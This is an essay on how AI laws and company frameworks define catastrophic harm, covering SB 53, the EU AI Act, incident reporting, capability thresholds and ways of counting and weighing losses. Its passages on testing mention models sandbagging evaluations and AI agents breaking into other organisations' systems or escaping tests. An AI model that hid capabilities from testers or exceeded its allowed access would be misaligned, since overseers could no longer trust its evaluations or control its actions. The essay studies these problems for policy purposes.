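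The drafters reply, in part, that other laws deal with present harms. In the weeks before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed several bills on harm AI was already causing, including one on non-consensual sexual images, according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. Wiener also denied that his bill was about remote possibilities. He told KQED that people are already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether to let AI make it easier. That is a fair reason to have a law on sudden catastrophes, but such a law doesn't help anyone whose losses build up slowly in an area where no other law applies.

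I think the most serious criticism of SB 53 is that developers assess themselves. A company sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its own models and decides what the results mean. It has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for what they must do. The legislature removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. A developer with a vague framework also has less to comply with than one that makes firm promises.

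SB 53's supporters argued that much of its benefit would come from public disclosure. The Assembly committee contrasted the law with tobacco regulation, which had lacked such disclosure because cigarette companies hid what they knew about cancer. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that companies had been managing these risks with no duty to inform the public. Anthropic, which supported the bill, said that without it, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also said the bill would formalise what it and many of its rivals already did, which explains some of the industry's support and suggests the law does not require much of them.

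These replies would be stronger if outsiders could check the assessments. False statements are illegal, but SB 53 excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Companies may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security. Whistleblowers may reveal some of what outsiders can't see, although the September amendments removed protection for contractors, who include many outside testers. Illinois's audits are a better way to check the assessments, if the auditors have enough access to disagree with the company.

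The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made the opposite complaint about scope. They argued that the law should apply according to a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. The governor's experts had given the same warning. The drafters partly conceded the point in the legislature's findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that another law may then be needed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 over its focus on large models, yet he signed this bill, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. He probably did so because its duties were lighter.

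### What is known about incidents so far?

California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries that do not name the companies involved. The Attorney General can obtain a penalty only through a civil lawsuit, so enforcement should be more visible than the incidents. New York and Illinois will start applying their laws on 1 January 2027.

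## Can the law test a model's capabilities instead of the harm?

Under SB 53, developers have to forecast an incident that has not happened. A capability threshold relies instead on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can find a hidden flaw in a program. Testers can run these before release, while the developer can still hold the model back. If the law applied only after people had died, the model responsible might already be running on thousands of computers.

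English law similarly requires a firearm certificate for an air rifle with a muzzle energy above 12 foot-pounds, even if its owner has only ever used it harmlessly. Police can measure the energy in minutes, without predicting what the owner will do. AI is harder to regulate this way because a frontier model has many abilities, most of them useful, and no single instrument measures the dangerous ones.

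### How does the EU AI Act identify the most dangerous models?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, calls the gravest risks from general-purpose models "systemic risk". Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on AI risk) reproduces online, sets three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
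- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

Systemic risk covers much more than catastrophic harm. The examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. The slow harms that SB 53 leaves out can therefore count as systemic risks. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

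High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever someone releases a better model. It would also be hard to apply on its own, because a developer would need to know how its unfinished model compared with everyone else's.

The Act therefore adds a shortcut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Engineers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model from its parameters (the numbers it learns) and its tokens (the words, or pieces of words, in its training data):

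computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just enough for the presumption to apply.

The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. It can then contest the presumption, though the Commission can reject its argument. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk. Evidence that the company is careful or that its customers are respectable would not be enough.

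The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. (This panel is separate from the UN's, though Bengio sits on both.) Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the relevant factors, starting with the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. A model's reach is also a factor, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

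Classification creates duties but does not make a model illegal. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks and reporting incidents.

### What does the Code of Practice add?

The Act says little about how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts supplied the detail in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool, so a developer may comply with the Act in some other way. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess:

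- **Weapons:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

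The cyber category covers a model that makes attacks much easier for criminals, which SB 53's list probably does not cover. SB 53's list also omits manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health and the concentration of power.

For each of the four risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It says which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. Before release, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must reduce it before proceeding.

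That is stricter than anything in SB 53, but the signatory writes its own tiers and its own test of what is acceptable. It must estimate both probability and severity, but it may do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company could follow the Code without specifying a number of deaths.

### What counts as a "serious incident"?

The AI Act has a separate test for harm that has already happened. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

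| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A single death meets the test, so the threshold is far below any ordinary idea of catastrophe. Unlike SB 53, the test also covers stolen weights before anybody is hurt. The drafters were less careful with infrastructure, where an incident must be both "serious" and "irreversible". Engineers can reverse most power failures, so a three-week blackout that killed people might fall outside the category with a two-day deadline and be covered because of the deaths, under a category with a longer deadline.

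Signatories do not have to file a separate report for a near miss, which is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. They only have to include near misses when a pattern of them seems connected to an incident they are reporting.

### What has enforcement shown since August 2026?

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

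The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, began by sending companies formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. The Office sent one set to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and another to developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

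OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and where the EU was affected.

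Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for the Code, because its deadlines start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

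The incidents also exposed a dispute about when the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers say it does not. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

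The official's reading makes sense as policy, since a model's escape from the laboratory should not exempt the company from the law. But it would mean that the Act starts to apply only when the test goes wrong, and the precautions it requires should be in place before then. The Code is better on this point because its signatories, including both companies, promise to manage systemic risk during development as well, though a court might hesitate to enforce a voluntary promise that goes beyond the Act's scope.

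Virkkunen described the Commission's questions as the first step and said investigations could follow, though several news reports called the questions themselves an investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urges the EU to go further, with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used.

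### Where do the developers draw their own lines?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links capabilities to safeguards. Companies have come closest to defining catastrophic harm in these policies.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model rates High if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical. These definitions may change, since Axios reported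 in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's figures are far higher than California's. An attack that killed 300 people would be well above SB 53's threshold of 50 but below OpenAI's "thousands". A model that could cause only attacks of that size might pose a catastrophic risk under state law but no risk of severe harm under OpenAI's policy.

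Anthropic used almost the same figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the new version drops the pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its response to a dangerous capability now depends partly on how capable other companies' models are.

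The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the weapons level if it provides help that would add expected harm "at severe scale", which leaves the company to judge what counts as severe.

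A few of these decisions became public in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 1 September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

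Even OpenAI's highest capability level therefore leads to restrictions rather than a ban. But Virkkunen has told reporters that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI could answer that the danger lay in capabilities it had withheld from the public. The strength of that answer depends on how well the restrictions work, which a capability level does not measure.

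### Is computation a good stand-in for danger?

Models trained with more computation may be more capable on average, but a regulator would much rather measure capability directly. Training methods improve, so a later model can do the same things with less computation. Small, specialised models may also be dangerous, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concedes that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, or through scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps.

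The threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But they warned in 2025 that a threshold of 10^25 operations might soon fail to distinguish the most advanced models, with estimates of hundreds of models above it within a few years. A small regulator could then spend much of its time on models that nobody considers dangerous.

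Defenders say the computation threshold helps a regulator decide which models to examine first, and they do not claim that it measures danger. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that developers plan and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before it exists. No capability test can provide this advance notice. The Act also lets developers contest the presumption, lets the Commission designate smaller models and requires it to update the threshold when necessary. These corrections answer most of the objection, provided that the Commission has the staff to make them.

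If high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, a model can drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, puts models with publicly available weights only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Suppose that in 2026 only the best models can help a novice make a pathogen. By 2028, dozens might be able to, without matching that year's most advanced models. The definition would no longer cover them, even though more people would have access to the dangerous capability. A regulator worried about pathogens would need a capability threshold that stays fixed as the frontier moves.

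### Can a test miss what a model can do?

If a model writes a working exploit, the tester knows it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, which researchers call under-elicitation. A criminal with better tools may later succeed with the same model, so a failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one.

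A model that detects a test may also show less harmful capability than it has, which Casper and Mindermann call sandbagging. They describe behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. A developer that relied on such a test could honestly place its model in too low a tier.

Tests can also overstate the danger. Casper and Mindermann report that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse. Growing a pathogen takes more than answering difficult questions, so they ask for "uplift studies", which measure how much a model actually helps a would-be attacker.

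The Code addresses several of these problems. Testers must be as skilled as the attackers they are worried about and have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The safety margin must allow for the possibility that tests fail to bring out everything the model can do. Companies must normally bring in independent evaluators, but a company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. Statistics can partly determine how many tests are enough, but more tests will not help much if the model behaves differently in all of them from how it behaves in real use.

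### What if defences improve?

A capability leads to harm only if nothing stops it. A model that designs a pathogen is less dangerous if the companies that sell synthetic DNA refuse suspicious orders. The same test score could therefore mean a serious risk one year and a modest one the next, or a greater risk in a country with weak hospitals than elsewhere.

The Code lists the balance between offence and defence among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories should consider it. Casper and Mindermann go further and treat society's resilience as a form of safety in its own right, because misuse and malfunctions are growing despite efforts to prevent them. A developer has an interest in overestimating that resilience, since it could justify releasing a model sooner, and does not control the hospitals or DNA companies that contribute to it.

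Defenders of capability thresholds can accept all this if the threshold only decides which models need an assessment, and the assessment considers safeguards and outside defences. The objection is much stronger against an automatic ban, which would keep a useful model off the market after the danger had passed. The frequency of assessments also matters. The Code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if the risks change materially. That may be too slow for cybersecurity, where Casper and Mindermann report that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

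## How large must the harm be, and how should it be counted?

Capability thresholds still require a judgment about how much harm is too much, because somebody has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to restrict. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths and California's is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and both give an amount of financial damage as an alternative. Before choosing a figure, a drafter has to decide what the law will count and when it will add separate losses together.

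### What can a law count?

Even a death toll depends on deciding which deaths an event caused. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official toll stood at 64 for months. Researchers at George Washington University then compared the deaths recorded through February 2018 with the number expected without the storm, and estimated 2,975 extra deaths, a figure the government adopted. The first count had largely missed people who died later, many of them probably because power cuts and blocked roads interrupted their medical care. If failing AI agents had caused the same power cuts, a toll of 64 would have passed California's casualty figure but not OpenAI's, and a toll of 2,975 would have passed both.

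California counts a serious injury the same as a death. Britain's railway industry counts ten major injuries as one death when it adds up harm, so 51 people in hospital with major injuries would count as about five deaths. Weights like these stop injuries from dominating the total, though a person who will never walk again may not accept that their injury counts as a tenth of a death.

Harm measured in money is easy to add up, and the total can include damage that kills nobody. But the same destruction costs less where buildings and equipment are cheap, so the loss of a poor district's only hospital may add little to the total. Inflation also lowers the real value of a fixed threshold without anybody voting for the change. At 3% a year, $1 billion would be worth about $550 million in today's money after 20 years.

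For the loss of water or power, separate minimums for the number of people affected and the duration would be better than a single figure that multiplies the two. Ten million people without electricity for one day and one million without it for ten days both come to 10 million person-days, but the longer outage is far more dangerous because hospital generators run out of fuel and households run out of stored water.

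Damage to institutions has no natural unit. Türk warned on 14 September that failures of AI agents could "strike at the heart of democratic institutions", according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, and said that AI safety must protect institutions and future generations as well as people. A law could base its threshold on an event that officials must record, such as the annulment of a national election. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of an online influence campaign. But this test would detect harm only where the courts still worked, so it would miss a case where a ruler had used AI to take control of them.

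Türk also spoke of "irreversible change" affecting generations. Permanence alone is a poor test, because every death is permanent and so a single death would meet it. It is more useful for separating harms of similar size, such as damage to a power grid, which engineers can repair, and the release of a pathogen, which nobody can undo once the pathogen has begun to spread.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

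The UN already has a way to judge severity based on people's rights instead of deaths or money, in the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. According to the official commentary, which appears in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of a company's impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The Principles are not binding by themselves, although some national laws contain similar duties.

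The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide by Türk's office, explains the three terms:

- Scale is how grave the impact is.
- Scope is the number of people it affects now or will affect later.
- Irremediable character means any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

If a factory poisons a village's drinking water, the scale of the harm is grave because people need the water to live, but the scope may be only a few hundred people. The company can clean the water, but it cannot remedy permanent damage to a child's health. Grave scale, wide scope or irremediability is enough on its own to make an impact severe, so the poisoning would qualify even though the village is small.

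Compensation matters in this test only if it can restore the victim. If a bank's AI agent loses $500 of a customer's money, the bank can repay it, but no payment can bring back a dead parent. The speed of the remedy also matters, and the guide gives the example of workers who are unfairly dismissed. If the remedy takes too long, they may have moved away for other jobs, and the company can no longer easily reinstate them.

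A company also cannot offset harm to one person's rights with a benefit to someone else. By that principle, an AI developer could not subtract the number of patients its model had saved from the number of people it had killed. A regulator might still consider the benefits when deciding whether to take the model off the market, but they would not reduce the size of the harm.

The deepfakes that sexualised an estimated 1.2 million children show how much the choice of measure matters. They are severe on all three counts because they violate the children's privacy and dignity, they affect very many people, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. But they would not reach California's figures, because the images need not injure anyone physically or destroy any property.

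A legislature could not copy the test unchanged, however. The United Nations describes severity as relative to a company's other impacts, because the Principles use it to decide which problem a company should deal with first. Every company therefore has a most severe impact, however minor. And if one characteristic is enough, a single wrongful death counts as severe, which is a good reason to act but too low a threshold for catastrophe. A drafter would have to set a minimum level for each characteristic or require more than one.

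The test does avoid one problem with the American laws, which reserve their main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. Under the Guiding Principles, a small company's impact can be as severe as a large one's. The guide's example is a firm with fewer than ten staff that buys minerals from a conflict zone, where its trade may support serious abuses.

Türk's office published a report in June 2026 on how states' duty of due diligence applies to AI. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report recommends regulating companies in line with the Guiding Principles and says that assessments must cover collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones. Counting these harms together matters most for judging scope. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* describes the report's concern that automated decisions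 can quickly affect whole populations, so that even a small error rate can affect many people. If a welfare system wrongly refused 1% of 10 million claims, it would deprive 100,000 people of money they were owed, but an official who reviewed the refusals one at a time would see only minor mistakes.

The same report is relevant to whether harm can be remedied. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises the report's warning that routine automation in government can make errors progressively harder to detect and correct. A wrong decision that an official could have reversed in a week may be beyond repair by the time anyone notices a pattern of errors.

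### From 50 people to a share of humanity

Researchers who study the worst disasters use much larger figures than lawmakers do. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic describe a global catastrophic risk as one that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". As a rough guide, they would include an event that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, but not one that caused 10,000 deaths, and they leave the range in between vague. Others have set the minimum as a share of humanity. Atkinson used 25% in 1999, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used 10% in 2016.

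| Definition | People | Money | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Deciding what developers must assess and disclose |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Deciding which safeguards a model needs |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | About 10 million deaths | About $10 trillion | Marking out a field of study |
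| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 10% of humanity, about 830 million today | None | Comparing threats to humanity |
| Atkinson | 25% of humanity, about 2.1 billion today | None | Comparing threats to humanity |

A minimum death toll of 10% of the world's population is very high. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which probably killed less than 3% of the people then alive, would not meet it. Neither would an event that killed everyone in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

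Some definitions have no number. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, has used a definition that covers harm to "a significant fraction of the world's population" or global disruption "far outside the range of historical experience". The second part could cover a collapse of trade or government that killed relatively few people at first. The definition of existential risk in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* has no number either, and even a billion deaths would not meet it if humanity recovered.

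The figures differ mainly because people use them for different purposes. A researcher choosing which threats to study can leave out a disaster that kills 500 people because other specialists already work on those, but a state legislature answers to the families of the 500. It also matters what happens once the figure is reached, since a low figure does little harm if it only leads to a report. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets no death toll because it deals with disaster planning, and officials can plan for a risk to civilisation without saying exactly where such a risk begins.

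A low threshold could also help prevent larger disasters. A model that can help somebody release a pathogen does not determine whether the outbreak stops at 50 victims or 50 million, so requiring developers to plan for the smaller event may also prevent the larger one. But a very bad coach crash can also kill 50 people. If the law calls harm on both scales "catastrophic", a regulator may spend as much effort on the smaller harm as on a pandemic.

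Definitions that include both deaths and money imply an exchange rate between them. Dividing California's $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million a person. The rate is roughly $100 million for OpenAI and $1 million for Bostrom and Cirkovic. The drafters may not have calculated these rates or meant to put a price on a life, but a higher rate makes the economic threshold harder to meet relative to the death threshold. OpenAI's death threshold is at least 20 times as high as California's, and its economic threshold is at least 100 times as high.

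### Is a billion dollars a catastrophe everywhere?

Imagine that an AI system destroys property worth exactly $1 billion. An absolute test considers only that sum, while a relative test compares it with something else, such as the annual output of the country where the damage occurs:

relative loss = loss ÷ annual output

A loss of $1 billion is about 0.003% of annual output, or about 18 minutes of production, in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, which is about the size of the American one. In a country that produces $2 billion a year, the same loss is half of annual output.

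Suppose the law sets an absolute threshold of $1 billion and a relative one of 5% of annual output. The relative threshold is $1.5 trillion in the large economy and $100 million in the small one.

| Loss | At least $1 billion | At least 5% of output | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in the large economy | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| $1 billion in the small economy | Met | Met | Met | Met |
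| $100 million in the small economy | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| $1 trillion in the large economy | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |

The absolute test misses a $100 million loss that could bankrupt the small state, and the relative test misses a $1 trillion loss that hardly anyone would call tolerable. A law that required a loss to meet only one of the tests would cover both, but it would also cover a $1 billion loss that would barely affect the large economy. The drafter could exclude that last case by raising the absolute threshold to $100 billion. The $1 trillion loss would still meet the absolute test, and both losses in the small state would still meet the relative one.

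A relative test depends heavily on the unit of comparison. A city in the large economy might also lose half its annual output, and its residents would suffer as much as those of the small state. But they could expect help from the rest of the country, which is a good reason to compare losses with national output. That comparison also fits Tran's description of catastrophic harm as damage beyond a state's capacity to remedy. If the law allowed comparisons with ever smaller units, any loss could count as enormous, even a house fire that costs one family everything it owns.

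Developers would object that they cannot know where their model will do damage. With customers in every country, they would have to plan for the lowest threshold anywhere, which in this example is $100 million. The small state could answer that it has no say in how the developer builds the model and no money to repair the damage.

Relative tests are much harder to defend for deaths. A threshold of 0.1% of the population would be about ten people in Tuvalu and more than 1.4 million in India. A law that required so many more Indians to die before it applied would be hard to reconcile with the equal worth of human lives. Still, an absolute number can overlook a small community. If an AI-designed pathogen killed 40 members of an indigenous people of 300, it would threaten the group's survival without reaching California's casualty figure. The United Nations advises companies to take account of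 such groups because these groups may suffer the most severe impacts. A drafter could allow for them by using a relative test only to lower the threshold for deaths.

### When do many small harms make one large one?

A $1 billion loss can also build up gradually. One faulty AI agent might destroy $1 billion of property in a day. A single flaw in a widely used model could cause the same total loss through a thousand failures that cost $1 million each. At one failure a day, that would take about two years and nine months.

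The one-day disaster meets the $1 billion test whatever the law provides about linked events. For the thousand failures, the result depends on whether the law adds them together and over what period, which lawyers call a time window:

| Rule for adding losses | Most the law can count | At least $1 billion | 5% of output in the small economy | 5% of output in the large economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
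| Each event separately | $1 million | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Linked events within 30 days | $30 million | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Linked events within 365 days | $365 million | Not met | Met after 100 days | Not met |
| Linked events within three years | $1 billion | Met on the last day | Met after 100 days | Not met |

A law that accepted either test would apply in the small state after 100 days, provided the window was long enough. In the large economy it would apply only with the three-year window, and only because of the absolute figure. If the same thousand failures had happened within a month, even the 30-day window would have been enough. A short window therefore favours a patient attacker, or a company that lets a fault continue at a low level.

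The window's starting date matters too. If losses of $1.2 billion are spread evenly from October to March, each calendar year contains $600 million, which is below the threshold. A rolling window, which covers any 12 months in a row, would count all $1.2 billion. For deaths, the window also has to allow for delay, as the two tolls from Puerto Rico show.

A long time window would include far too much without a rule on which events to count together. Traffic accidents kill about 1.2 million people worldwide each year, so they pass the figure of 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Cirkovic in less than nine years. People do not usually call this a global catastrophe, because no single failure links the crashes. A rule that grouped everything done by the same AI model would also include too much. If a chatbot's 500 million users each lost $2 to bad advice, their losses would count as a single harm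 of $1 billion.

Harms from malfunctions are better counted together when they share a flaw, and harms from attacks when they share a plan, like the "scheme" in California's July 2025 draft. Whichever link the law uses, its wording must be exact. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two aircraft strikes were two insured events, each with a limit of about $3.5 billion. Some insurers' terms treated losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single event, and the courts ruled that those insurers owed only one payment. Other insurers had left "occurrence" undefined, and a jury found that the strikes were two occurrences.

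Harm of this kind has already happened, although it involved simple automation and not a frontier model. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used averaged income data to claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 welfare recipients who did not owe it, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. Each claim was tiny by the standards of any catastrophe law, but all of them relied on the same unlawful method of calculation, so a rule on common flaws would have linked them. The drafter would still have to say whether to count the debts the government claimed or the A$751 million it collected, and neither sum would include the distress of people who could not prove that they owed nothing.

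Grouping events by a common flaw does not help when the harm comes from several developers' systems. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that the June 2026 report calls for due diligence to capture the cumulative effects of multiple AI agents. To do this, a law could group events by victim instead of by cause. If propagandists used a hundred models to disrupt one election, the law could treat the damage as a single harm. The total might be large enough to count as catastrophic, even though each developer could show that its model had contributed only about a hundredth of it.

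## How likely must the harm be, and what would count as proof?

Once a law specifies which losses to add together, a court can decide whether a past harm was large enough. For a future harm, the law must also specify how likely the harm has to be. Suppose one AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people in the coming year, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of killing 60. Both death tolls are above California's figure of 50. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 100 expected deaths for the first system and 30 for the second, so a regulator who went by expected deaths would deal with the first system before the second.

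A test of whether harm is "foreseeable", like the one in SB 53, would probably reverse that order. Anyone would foresee a harm that had a 50% chance of happening, but a developer could call a 1 in 10,000 chance far-fetched. A law that required the harm to be more likely than not would cover neither system, since that requires a chance above 50%.

Courts have had to decide when a risk of harm is too small to matter. In 1951 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball hit a woman in the road outside its ground. Players had hit balls into the road only about six times in 30 years, and the judges thought a reasonable person could disregard so small a risk. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, qualified this in 1966 in a case about oil that leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour and caught fire. It held that a reasonable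 person would not ignore even a small risk of serious damage if the risk was easy to remove. By that reasoning, a developer with an easy way to reduce the million-death risk would have to use it, but neither court set a probability below which a risk can be ignored.

A numerical threshold would also need to state the period it covers and whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. A chance of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1 in 200 over 50 years. If 20 developers each ran a separate risk of that size, the chance of at least one disaster in any year would be about 1 in 500. A limit for each developer would therefore let the total risk grow as more companies joined the industry.

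### Why can aviation put a number on catastrophe?

In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, "catastrophic" has a fixed meaning. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that such a failure is "extremely improbable", and the guidance gives ranges for each level of severity:

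| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | 1 in a billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the last figure by test-flying an aircraft. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft needs only one of its two pumps, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during an hour's flight, the chance of losing both in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, but only if the pumps fail independently. If they share a power supply, one fault could stop both. The FAA therefore counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show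 that they are independent, and with few exceptions it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from rough arithmetic that British regulators did when they certified Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, which suggested a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them. Their assumptions were crude, but they had a real accident rate to start from, and nobody has one for an AI catastrophe.

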